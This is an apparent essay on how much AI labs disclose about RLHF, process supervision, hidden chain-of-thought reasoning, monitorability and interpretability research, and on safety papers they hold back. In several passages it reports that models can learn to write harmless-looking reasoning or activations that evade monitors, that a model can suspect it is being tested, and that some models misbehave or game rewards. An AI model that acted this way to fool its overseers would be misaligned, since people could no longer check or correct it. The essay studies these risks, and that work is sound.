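Other labs now disclose about as little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 points of disclosure. Thirty-four of these concern what goes into a model, such as its data, the people who produced it, the computing power and the stages of training. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34.

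Some of those points cover details that Ouyang and colleagues published freely in 2022. The index covers where a developer gets its human-made data, what instructions it gives the workers and where they live. The InstructGPT paper named the two firms through which OpenAI found its contractors, said most of them lived in the United States and Southeast Asia, and included an appendix on their instructions. The index does not score RLHF separately, so a lab could in principle explain its feedback training well and still do badly overall, though with three points to cover everything, there is little room for that.

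The average score on the index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the two scores are hard to compare because only nine of the 100 points stayed the same and several became stricter. The drop in the number of companies preparing their own reports for the index, from 14 in 2024 to seven in 2025, is a clearer sign of decline. Anthropic was among those that dropped out. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from a good one.

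Developers that let anyone download their models are not necessarily more open about how they made them. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points overall, and IBM earned all 34 points for inputs. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30. Like the other top scorers, IBM sells mainly to businesses. It is not racing to build the most capable model, so its secrets are worth less to rivals. Even a secretive developer shares something when it releases a model, because others can study the model's behaviour or train their own models on its answers.

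The fullest accounts tend to come from groups with no commercial product to protect. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, published the data, code and training settings for its Tülu 3 models in 2024. Anthropic's human preference comparisons from 2022 also remain public.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* notes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly call for private disclosure. The report covers what models do after release, not how labs train them. But private disclosure would also suit a training recipe, since a regulator could read it without competitors seeing it.

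A newcomer can therefore still get the idea of RLHF, the formulas and a respectable set of starting instructions for free. The leading labs have kept private the current comparisons, the reward models trained on them and the working recipe, all of which take money and time to reproduce. Even in 2022, Bai and colleagues were retraining their reward models about once a week on fresh judgements of their latest models, and they remarked that this kind of training depends on many small tricks that people find only by experiment.

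## Rewarding correct reasoning steps, and hiding the reasoning

Language models solve maths problems better when they write out their working first, which researchers call a chain of thought. Anyone training a model to reason then has to decide what to reward. Outcome supervision gives feedback on the final answer alone. Process supervision gives feedback on each step of the working. Suppose a model multiplies 12 by 15 like this:

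1. 10 × 15 = 150
2. 2 × 15 = 40
3. 150 + 40 = 180

The answer is correct only because the mistake in step 3 cancels the mistake in step 2. Outcome supervision gives the answer full marks, while process supervision marks step 2 as wrong. If the model had added correctly and answered 190, outcome supervision would have shown that there was a mistake but not where, which is little help when the working is thirty lines long.

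The safety argument for process supervision is that a model rewarded only for results may learn to get them in ways nobody would approve of. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared rewarding reasoning steps with rewarding final answers, using primary-school maths problems at DeepMind. The final answers were about equally good, so on this evidence a competitor had little reason to want process feedback, although it did help when the reasoning itself had to be right.

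### 800,000 marked steps

OpenAI repeated the comparison with harder problems and far more feedback. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had a version of GPT-4 write many solutions to each problem in MATH, a collection of competition problems. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. A reward model trained on these marks estimated the chance that each step was right, and the solution's score was the product of those chances. Ten steps at 98 percent each give a score of 82 percent. If one of the ten drops to 10 percent, the score falls to 8 percent.

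For each test problem, the reward model picked the best of 1,860 solutions. Its pick was right on 78.2 percent of 500 problems that the researchers had kept out of the training data. A reward model trained on final answers did only slightly better than a majority vote, which simply takes the most common answer. The researchers also used 234 questions from exams too recent for GPT-4 to have seen, with 100 solutions to each:

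| Exam | Process supervision | Outcome supervision | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10/12 (maths competitions) | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All questions | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the feedback. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the solutions were identical and only the feedback differed, using the large reward model instead of human markers to provide it. Process supervision did better at every training set size.

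The researchers concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax. OpenAI's public announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), added the qualifier "at least in the math domain". In a LessWrong thread of the same title, a reader objected that the experiments measured capability and related to safety only by analogy. That seems right, because the researchers did not test whether process supervision made a model more honest or less inclined to cheat. They showed that the reward model was good at choosing among 1,860 attempts at a maths question, which takes a lot of computation, but they did not use it to train the model that wrote the solutions.

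OpenAI released all the marks, about 800,000 after filtering, along with the instructions it gave the markers. Two months earlier, the GPT-4 report had withheld nearly everything about that model's training. Lightman and colleagues hoped the data would encourage alignment research elsewhere. The data was probably less useful to a rival than its size suggests. To get the most out of each mark, the researchers had mostly selected convincing solutions with wrong answers, and only 14 percent of the solutions in the set end correctly. The set therefore gives a model few good solutions to imitate, and a reward model trained on it learns to catch GPT-4's mistakes, which may differ from those of a rival's model.

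### Why o1's reasoning stayed private

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before it answers. On the AIME, a competition for strong American high school students, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems, compared with 12 percent for its predecessor, GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credited reinforcement learning but did not describe the rewards, so outsiders could not tell whether the training had used grades for individual reasoning steps.

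Users could not read the reasoning either, only a model-written summary of it. Developers who built products on o1 did not get even the summary, according to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, although they paid for all the hidden text.

OpenAI gave three reasons for hiding the reasoning, which were user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring it. On monitoring, OpenAI explained that a company that can read a model's unaltered reasoning may notice, for example, that the model is planning to manipulate a user. This works only if nobody has trained the reasoning to look acceptable, so it may contain things the company does not want to show the public. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages.

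OpenAI did not explain what it meant by competitive advantage. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison took it to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train their models on reasoning it had paid to develop.

A competitor that sees only a model's final answer, such as "180", learns one fact. If it also sees the reasoning, including false starts and corrections, it has an example for its own model to imitate, and it can collect hundreds of thousands more by asking questions. It can then copy much of the effect of the method that produced the reasoning, even if that method stays secret. This is called distillation, and rival labs have since worked together to prevent it.

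The monitoring argument is in tension with OpenAI's earlier work. In 2023 OpenAI recommended rewarding a chain of thought that people endorse, but in 2024 it said it could not train user preferences or compliance with its policies onto the chain of thought. The two positions are compatible if a company grades steps only for correctness. But OpenAI also said in the 2024 announcement that teaching the model its safety rules, and how to reason about them, had made the model safer. On difficult harmful requests, the share of safe responses rose from 71 percent for GPT-4o to 93 percent for o1-preview, the early version of o1. OpenAI didn't explain how it had taught the model to reason about the rules without training compliance onto the reasoning.

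### What DeepSeek gave away

Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and let everyone read its reasoning. It also published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone could run it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training in detail, including the settings and some failed attempts.

The paper also gives good evidence of how much visible reasoning helps a rival. DeepSeek trained a smaller model, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen, in two separate ways. The model solved 47.0 percent of the 2024 AIME problems after large-scale reinforcement learning, and 72.6 percent after learning to imitate 800,000 samples generated with R1. Imitation also needed far less computing power. A rival copying from a public chat window would have a harder time than DeepSeek, which could generate and select samples as it liked, but the gap of nearly 26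 points still suggests that c, the lead a lab gives up by sharing, is large for raw reasoning.

DeepSeek's own recipe is simple. To train a first version, R1-Zero, it had the model write 16 answers to each question and checked them automatically. Each answer then got a score relative to the others:

score = (its reward − the average reward) / the standard deviation of the rewards

If correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct, each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. It also rewarded putting the reasoning in the right format, but not the quality of any step, so the lucky calculation of 12 × 15 would have earned as much as a sound one. R1-Zero's AIME score nevertheless rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. The finished R1 reached 79.8 percent, compared with 79.2 percent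 for o1.

DeepSeek had tried rewarding individual steps and dropped the method. It found that steps are hard to define outside well-structured problems, that models have difficulty judging whether a step is correct, and that having people judge steps is too laborious at scale. A model in training also learns to exploit a reward model that grades steps, and retraining the reward model takes more computing power. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that such reward models are good at picking the best of several answers, which is what Lightman and colleagues had tested, so the two results don't conflict.

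DeepSeek's experience showed that a lab could match o1 without rewarding correct reasoning steps, and OpenAI has not shown that o1 depended on this method. It is therefore hard to fully believe that OpenAI published a safety method, found that it made models far more capable, and then hid the results. The reasoning itself had become valuable, and OpenAI had both a safety reason and a commercial reason to hide it.

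DeepSeek's choices also lend some support to the safety reason. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so for R1 DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language, which slightly reduced performance. It also graded the whole response for harmfulness, including the reasoning. OpenAI said that these kinds of pressure would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. The raw reasoning could also be embarrassing. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, R1 without DeepSeek's external filter scored 58 out of 100 for safety when testers looked only at its answers, and 35 when they included the reasoning. DeepSeek attributes R1's weak results on this test to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics.

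Secrecy gave OpenAI only a short lead. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages it trained on contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so some knowledge may have leaked that way. But DeepSeek also ran reinforcement learning on a small maths model from August 2024, before o1 was released. After this training, the model solved 22.3 percent of the AIME problems, compared with 7.9 percent for the version its makers had trained in the usual way. The basic method therefore works without copying o1's reasoning. OpenAI had also said publicly that o1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, which was probably a useful hint.

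### What rivals agreed to publish

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) made the case for keeping models' reasoning readable. Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and outside the industry wrote it together, as individuals rather than for their employers. (OpenAI later employed and then dismissed both lead authors and a third author, Jasmine Wang.) They argued that today's models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems, so an automated monitor that reads it can catch some misbehaviour before it does harm. Developers could accidentally lose this ability by training the reasoning to look good or by adopting designs that reason without words.

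They asked developers to do three things:

- build standard tests of how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning;
- publish the results, with the methods and limitations, in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models;
- use the scores when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

A developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if a newer one's reasoning is harder to follow. If it releases a model whose design makes the reasoning unreadable, it could record that decision in the system card.

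None of this requires a lab to reveal its reasoning traces or training recipe. A competitor can learn very little from a test score about how to build a better model, so c is close to zero, and every lab gains if the others can catch their models misbehaving. The researchers made no recommendation on whether to show users the reasoning. Showing it might help users spot problems, but it might also lead companies to train the reasoning to look safe.

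They also had doubts about process supervision. Rewarding particular steps might make a model reason more safely, but it might also make the written reasoning a less accurate guide to how the model reaches its decisions. Bowen Baker of OpenAI worked on both this paper and *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which had called process supervision inherently safer. Two years later, the method's capability gain looked more certain than its safety gain.

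In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, took up most of the proposals. Its *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers publish tests and report results "as appropriate", and that they avoid training the reasoning to look nice, "all else equal". The Forum is less neutral than the researchers were on public access to the reasoning. It declines to recommend disclosure and gives only the argument against it, that companies would feel pressure to sanitise the reasoning. It does not mention competitive advantage, which OpenAI openly gave in 2024 as one reason for hiding its models' reasoning.

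### What outsiders can check

OpenAI did much of what the joint paper asked. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced 13 tests in December 2025. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the test data and the scoring code with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, leaving out tests that relied on private or restricted data. OpenAI also added results to the system cards of older models, back to o3, and promised to report them for future reasoning models as long as monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. Guan and colleagues hoped that other developers "may also begin reporting" their scores, which suggests that few were doing so yet.

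Anthropic disclosed in a risk report on its Mythos model that a technical error had exposed about 8 percent of the chains of thought to the reward function during training. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, notes that the error also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic had reported a separate, earlier error that affected that model. Redwood took the repetition as a sign of poor procedures. A lab can avoid this kind of criticism by not disclosing its mistakes, so voluntary disclosure depends on a lab being willing to look worse than its rivals.

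OpenAI then found that it had made a similar mistake. The models that graded its systems during training could sometimes see the systems' reasoning, which happened in 1.5 percent of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Before publishing its findings, OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft and added answers to Redwood's most important questions. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees that the damage was probably small. It estimates that the evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern that the news would otherwise have caused.

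The reviewer could not settle the rest because OpenAI treats the scale of its reinforcement learning as commercially sensitive. Even very weak pressure on the reasoning could matter if the training run was big enough. The reviewer guessed that the run used ten trillion tokens (word fragments). If 1.5 percent of them were in affected attempts, and seeing the reasoning changed the grade in 1 percent of those, training would still have rewarded or punished what the model wrote in its reasoning across 1.5 billion tokens. An outsider who knew the true figure could compare the run with published experiments on how much training it takes to do damage. Redwood Research found OpenAI's case reasonable for a reader who trusts the company, but "absolutely not convincing" for one who assumes that it reports selectively.

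Models' written reasoning may become less informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026) points out that recent frontier models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which casts doubt on the future of monitoring. It also reports that training a model to keep its reasoning informative can work, though nobody yet knows how well the improvement survives further training. If models come to need less written reasoning, rivals will also have less to gain from copying it.

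## Interpretability research published in the open

When a model solves a problem without writing out its reasoning, a monitor can only examine the numbers the model computes along the way. Interpretability researchers try to find out what these numbers represent and how they produce the model's output. Labs that keep their training recipes private have published a lot of this research, often with working code.

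### How a model repeats a phrase

One well-studied example is the induction head. Most language models are transformers, which contain many small parts called attention heads. Each head brings information from earlier words in a text to the current one.

Suppose a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and, later, "The cat". An early head tags each word with the one before it, so "sat" carries the tag "cat". An induction head in a later layer matches the current word, "cat", to that tag and makes "sat" more likely to come next. The same steps repeat for the rest of the sentence. This also works for an invented surname that never appeared in the training data, because everything the head needs is in the text.

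Anthropic's *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson and colleagues, 2022) argued that induction heads do much more than copy. It proposed that they play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on artificial patterns by setting the output of every induction head to zero. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion got much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

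### What H3 took from it

A transformer compares each word with every earlier word, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. State space models instead keep a running summary of the text, which takes much less computation for long texts, but in 2022 they were clearly worse at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two small tests to investigate why. In the induction test, a model receives a string of symbols and must output the one that followed a special marker. In the recall test, it receives pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3" and must output the number paired with a given letter. Fu and colleagues chose these tests because Anthropic's researchers had argued in their paper that such skills account for most of a transformer's in-context learning.

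The older state space models did badly, so the researchers designed a new layer, H3, that could pass. One part of it stores the last few symbols, another can keep a symbol for the rest of the text, and multiplying their outputs lets the layer compare symbols. The layer is very nearly an induction head built by hand, since it stores the symbol that follows "a" and releases it when "a" comes up again.

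| Design | Induction test | Recall test | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces (older) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. These figures are for models of about 125 million parameters. H3 closed most of the gap with the transformer, and the computation it needs grows far more slowly with the length of the text. If a text grows from 1,000 words to 100,000, the computation needed for attention rises about 10,000-fold and that for H3 about 170-fold.

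The spillover looks smaller in the last column. H3 alone was three points better than Gated State Spaces, but the lead fell to 0.2 points once each design had two ordinary attention layers, which could do the induction task that Gated State Spaces had failed. Both hybrids beat the plain transformer. Most of the H3 hybrid's success therefore seems to come from mixing attention with layers that need less compute.

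It is also hard to say how much Anthropic's paper helped Fu and colleagues. The recall test came from elsewhere, and anyone could see that transformers were good at comparing and copying words. The paper gave them a reason to believe that these two skills were the ones that mattered, which probably saved them some searching.

At 2.7 billion parameters, the hybrid still had lower perplexity than transformers of the same size and generated text 2.4 times as fast. GPT-3, released two years earlier, was about 65 times as large. *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) built on H3 and drew on the induction heads paper, as the LessWrong post *Interpretability externalities case study* pointed out.

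Neither design displaced the transformer. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) still called transformers the dominant architecture for language. The leading labs no longer publish their designs, so outsiders can't rule out that one of them uses a descendant of H3. But Anthropic probably lost little, if anything, by publishing the induction heads paper.

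Less formal research may have had larger effects. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits years of research on attention, including why models focus so heavily on certain uninformative words, with "numerous fundamental improvements". If that work counts as interpretability, then H3, the best-known spillover, is not the most important one.

### Whether to publish

H3 worried some people in AI safety. Lawrence Chan recalled that their worry led to a discussion with Marius Hobbhahn, and the two then wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). ("Mechanistic" refers to work that explains a model's behaviour through its internal parts.)

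Hobbhahn and Chan argued for publishing because alignment is probably hard enough to need many people, and open work attracts newcomers and academics and lets outsiders find mistakes. The risk is that a finding might inspire a better design, as with H3, or give engineers tools for testing changes faster. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of only two capability papers that interpretability had motivated, but this did little to reassure them, because interpretability had not done much for alignment either. They expected that if it became good enough to help with either, it would help with both.

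Hobbhahn and Chan proposed deciding case by case, weighing how much a finding would advance alignment against how much it would advance capabilities. Another example of a known mechanism is safe to publish, and a method for detecting whether a model represents some concept usually is too. A basic insight into how networks work could change how people build them, so they advised showing it first to a few trusted people. They recommended caution by default and warned that a record of harmless papers is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless, because a few findings have most of the impact.

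One reader doubted that anyone could apply this rule to the most important findings. The reader argued that making AI powerful and making it safe belong to "one tech tree", just as the same physics led to both the reactor and the bomb. The reader added that people often learn which purpose an insight serves only years after publication. A tool that explained a Go-playing network well enough for a programmer to rewrite it by hand would be a major advance in alignment, but it would also show how to build a better network.

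Both sides cited the small size of the field. One commenter replied that publishing must help interpretability researchers more, because so few people work on interpretability and so many on capabilities. In the later thread about H3, a critic started from the same imbalance and concluded that most people who use a published insight will use it for capabilities. The case for publishing depends on how much one more idea is worth to each group. Another reader in that thread pointed out that a new way to reach a goal may help people a great deal if they have none, but not at all if they already have several. That favours publishing, as long as capabilities researchers really do have plenty of other ideas.

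People also disagreed about how the field makes progress. If progress depends on one great insight, a small trusted group could work in private without losing much. But if it depends on good software, secrecy would slow it a lot, because software improves when thousands of people use it, complain and fix things. One commenter preferred a world in which capabilities arrive six months sooner but everyone can look inside their models.

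Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, would have liked a large community whose members share everything with each other, share nothing with outsiders, and promise not to use the results to build stronger models. But Anthropic, which published the most interpretability research, builds such models. Some commenters thought its interpretability team was largely independent, while others suspected that colleagues' enthusiasm for useful results would influence what the team studied. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, opposed secrecy and thought it more important to choose the right research. Nanda argued that most work that would do harm if published is probably not worth doing.

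Chan did not think H3 should change many minds. Chan wrote that no capability gain credited to interpretability had lasted as models grew, but that one failure is weak evidence because so few new ideas of any kind last. Chan added that a single success could be very large. In the sharer's sum, c is usually close to zero for interpretability but occasionally very large.

### What the labs release now

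The labs have mostly kept publishing interpretability research. Researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind even worked together, along with academics and nonprofits, on a list of the field's unsolved problems, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool that turns activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a text, into sentences. It uses two extra copies of the model. One describes an activation in words, and the other rebuilds the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original, and a close match requires the description to carry much of the same information.

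Anthropic gave the tool to an automated auditor investigating a model with a hidden motive, which might, for example, lead it to put chocolate in every recipe. The auditor identified the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, compared with less than 3 percent using other tools. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the tool's descriptions suggested 16 percent of the time that Claude suspected it was being tested, although Claude never wrote this down. But the descriptions can be wrong, and some mention phrases that are not in the text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that training does not directly reward the descriptions for being faithful.

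Anthropic released the tool's training code and trained versions for several open models. A rival can therefore build a version for its own model, but nobody outside Anthropic can use the tool on Claude, because that requires access to Claude's activations.

Anthropic also shares unfinished work. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved way to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. They asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Their method includes an improvement from a variant, published on LessWrong, of an earlier Anthropic tool. They released code and a demonstration that runs on Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability tools. In November 2026, Neuronpedia (2026) listed 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its community.

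Google DeepMind's team has published its strategy as well as its results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda and seven colleagues, explains why the team gave up trying to reverse-engineer models completely and now picks practical problems on which it can measure progress. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cited research published by Anthropic, a rival lab, as one reason for the change. In that research, a simple way of adjusting a model's activations had worked better than more complex methods.

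### Monitors in production

Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026). It said it had moved from its long-term goal of fully explaining neural networks to work likely to help safety within 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another is that Claude has misbehaved towards real people and systems, and Anthropic needs to find out why.

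Lindsey reported that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though the team does not yet trust them as a primary defence. In May, the company still considered natural language autoencoders too compute-intensive to run on every word of a long transcript.

Anthropic has published a method that it uses in its own safety work. When it released the autoencoder code, it had already used the tool to check Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. The production monitors are too new to show whether using a method in products makes a lab less willing to publish it. A lab would have a safety reason to withhold some details, because people who know exactly what a monitor detects can try to evade it. Hobbhahn and Chan similarly worried in 2023 that developers would train their models against published tests for deception until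 the tests no longer caught anything. A lab could address both problems by describing the method and keeping the particular monitor private.

### Interpretability for sale

Interpretability can also earn money directly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described two areas where not understanding AI causes problems. One is decisions that the law requires companies to explain, and the other is science, where models predict DNA and protein sequences without showing biologists why.

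Goodfire sells interpretability products for language models and the life sciences, and also publishes research. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied individual neurons, the smallest computing units, in an open model from Alibaba. Switching off the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. Short written descriptions of what neurons do could be used to distinguish passages that a neuron responds to from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

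A companion essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata), describes a spillover in the opposite direction, in which capability research made a network easier to understand without extra work from interpretability researchers. Almost no neurons in the last layer of a famous early image model were easy to interpret. After ordinary design changes that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn, 99 to 100 percent of them were.

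Publishing is partly advertising for a company like Goodfire, because a paper about a freely available model shows customers what the company can do without revealing anything about the customers' models.

Using interpretability to steer training is more contentious. The mildest form is diagnosis. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic used its autoencoders to help find the training data responsible. This improved the product, and hardly anyone would object. People disagree more about rewarding a model during training for what its activations look like. Nanda suggested in 2023 that combining interpretability with RLHF could easily improve both capabilities and alignment, and thought it important to try, but also recognized that it might break the interpretability tools and make failures harder to spot. The model could learn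 to produce activations that look harmless, much as a model can learn to write harmless-looking reasoning when developers grade its reasoning.

### Why the field has stayed open

Labs have had little to lose by publishing interpretability research. A rival that reads about induction heads learns about its own model but still has to work out how to improve it, and the best-known attempt to do so, H3, did not change what the industry builds. Labs can also publish an interpretability method without the model they developed it for, since open models are good enough for demonstrations. By contrast, most of the value of RLHF was in the current human judgements and the many small tricks.

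Labs that publish interpretability research also get a lot in return. The field is young and its ideas build on one another, and Stein's model predicts that competitors will keep talking under those conditions. Universities do useful work that labs can use for free. For example, Muşat and colleagues at ETH Zürich worked out mathematically how induction heads form during training and how long this takes. Publishing its methods also makes a lab's safety claims easier to believe, because outsiders can at least test the methods on another model.

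These reasons are strongest while interpretability has modest practical use. Labs would probably first become secretive about using it to steer training, because a method that reliably improved models by adjusting their internals would be a training recipe, and labs already keep those secret.

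## Safety papers delayed or withheld

Outsiders see only the safety papers that a lab's managers approve. Labs rarely announce decisions not to publish, so most of the evidence about delayed and withheld papers comes from current and former staff, some of them anonymous.

### Google DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists who spoke to the newspaper thought the company was protecting its edge in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers had to convince several staff members before publishing. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, some papers were never published, including ones with sensitive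 information about Gemini, Google's main AI model, and comparisons in which Gemini did badly.

DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could still contribute to the field. It acknowledged that the policy had changed.

Companies have a clear reason to apply such rules to capability research. A rival could immediately use a better method for training Gemini, but six months later it may have found the method itself or moved on to something else. There is less evidence that safety research has been delayed, since the reports describe an embargo on generative AI papers but don't name a safety paper that it held up. In the nearest case, Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says that DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, reportedly because it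 did not want to appear hostile. Competition would have been an odd reason to withhold that research, since publishing a rival's flaws hurts the rival more than it hurts DeepMind.

Better evidence comes from Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems and left DeepMind a month before the newspaper's report. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting approval for security and privacy papers had become considerably harder over several years, and that the only way to publish had been to push papers through regardless of the rules. Carlini kept the specific complaints private, so outsiders can't tell whether DeepMind was worried about competitors. Part of the disagreement was about wording, since Carlini wanted papers without "the puff of a PR release" or the hedging of a legal document. This suggests that DeepMind was at least partly worried about its image and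 legal risk.

### Did the rules drive researchers away?

The stricter rules may also have made it harder for DeepMind to hire and keep staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers suggested that the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who care about research.

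The timing doesn't prove this, because too much else changed in those three years. Google merged DeepMind with its other AI lab, Google Brain, in 2023 and organised the combined lab more tightly around Gemini. Rivals offered large salaries, or shares in companies that were expected to go public. Five current and former employees who spoke to Nolan about the departures cited money, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. Growth also explains some of the difference between labs. Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left in 2025, but its research staff had been growing by about 152 percent a year, and a company growing that fast will have far more arrivals than departures whatever its publication rules.

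The details of who left don't settle the question either. DeepMind lost language-model researchers and gained robotics researchers. An embargo on generative AI papers could explain this, but so could rivals paying the most for people who can build language models. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 39 percent went to Anthropic or OpenAI, which disclose almost nothing about how they train their models, so few of them can have moved for the freedom to publish capability research. A better test would be to compare DeepMind's language-model researchers whose papers fell under the embargo with those whose papers did not, since rivals would presumably have made both groups similar offers.

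### Closed-door safety research

The fullest discussion of withheld safety research is *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post by a participant in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The writer was confident that the leading labs withhold some safety research but much less sure why, and called withholding it for commercial gain "safety hoarding".

The evidence is mostly testimony, and people who have worked at OpenAI disagree. Calvin French-Owen wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said OpenAI published most of its research relevant to existential risk (human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). Both could be right, because French-Owen was describing a company that worked mainly on practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and bioweapons. But Steven Adler, a former employee, met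 resistance on several projects that drew attention to existential risk, and Gao acknowledged that he may be unusually good at ignoring such pressure.

A former OpenAI policy researcher said it had become much harder to publish research that described a problem without offering a solution. Daniel Kokotajlo, also a former employee, had made a similar complaint to Fortune (2024), describing a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of AGI, AI that can do most things people can. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was considered appropriate to publish. These accounts suggest that OpenAI worried more about bad publicity than about helping a rival.

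The post gives several reasons why a lab might withhold safety research to stay ahead. Business customers pay for reliability, and a technique that stops a model from gaming its training rewards, for example, also makes the model more useful. If governments tighten the law, a lab that can already comply may take customers from those that can't. A lab might even hide a breakthrough that is too expensive to use, to avoid criticism for not using it.

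Direct evidence of the competitive motive comes from the self-driving car industry. In an interview study published in April 2025, Sandhaus and colleagues found that companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. One interviewee called data "the new gold". But safety is a large part of the capability in that industry, because a company can't sell rides in a driverless car until the car is reasonably safe. AI labs, by contrast, have been able to sell chatbots that still make things up. They might behave more like the car companies if customers or regulators demanded proof of safety before a sale.

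Labs also have ordinary reasons for not publishing. A good paper takes a lot of work, and many engineering improvements are too small to deserve one. The writer thought such reasons probably explained most unpublished safety research. Some work should stay private, such as a method for bypassing the safeguards of a model already in use. Publishing could also affect later models, which may learn from papers about misbehaving AI that misbehaviour is expected of them, but the writer doubted that this risk outweighed the benefits of publishing.

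Secrecy wastes effort when several labs solve the same problem separately, and a lab may release a model that a rival's unpublished method would have made safer. The post also says secrecy might help, because labs that can't copy their rivals' safety research may have to build their own safety teams, which leaves them less to spend on capabilities. But a careless lab might not build one.

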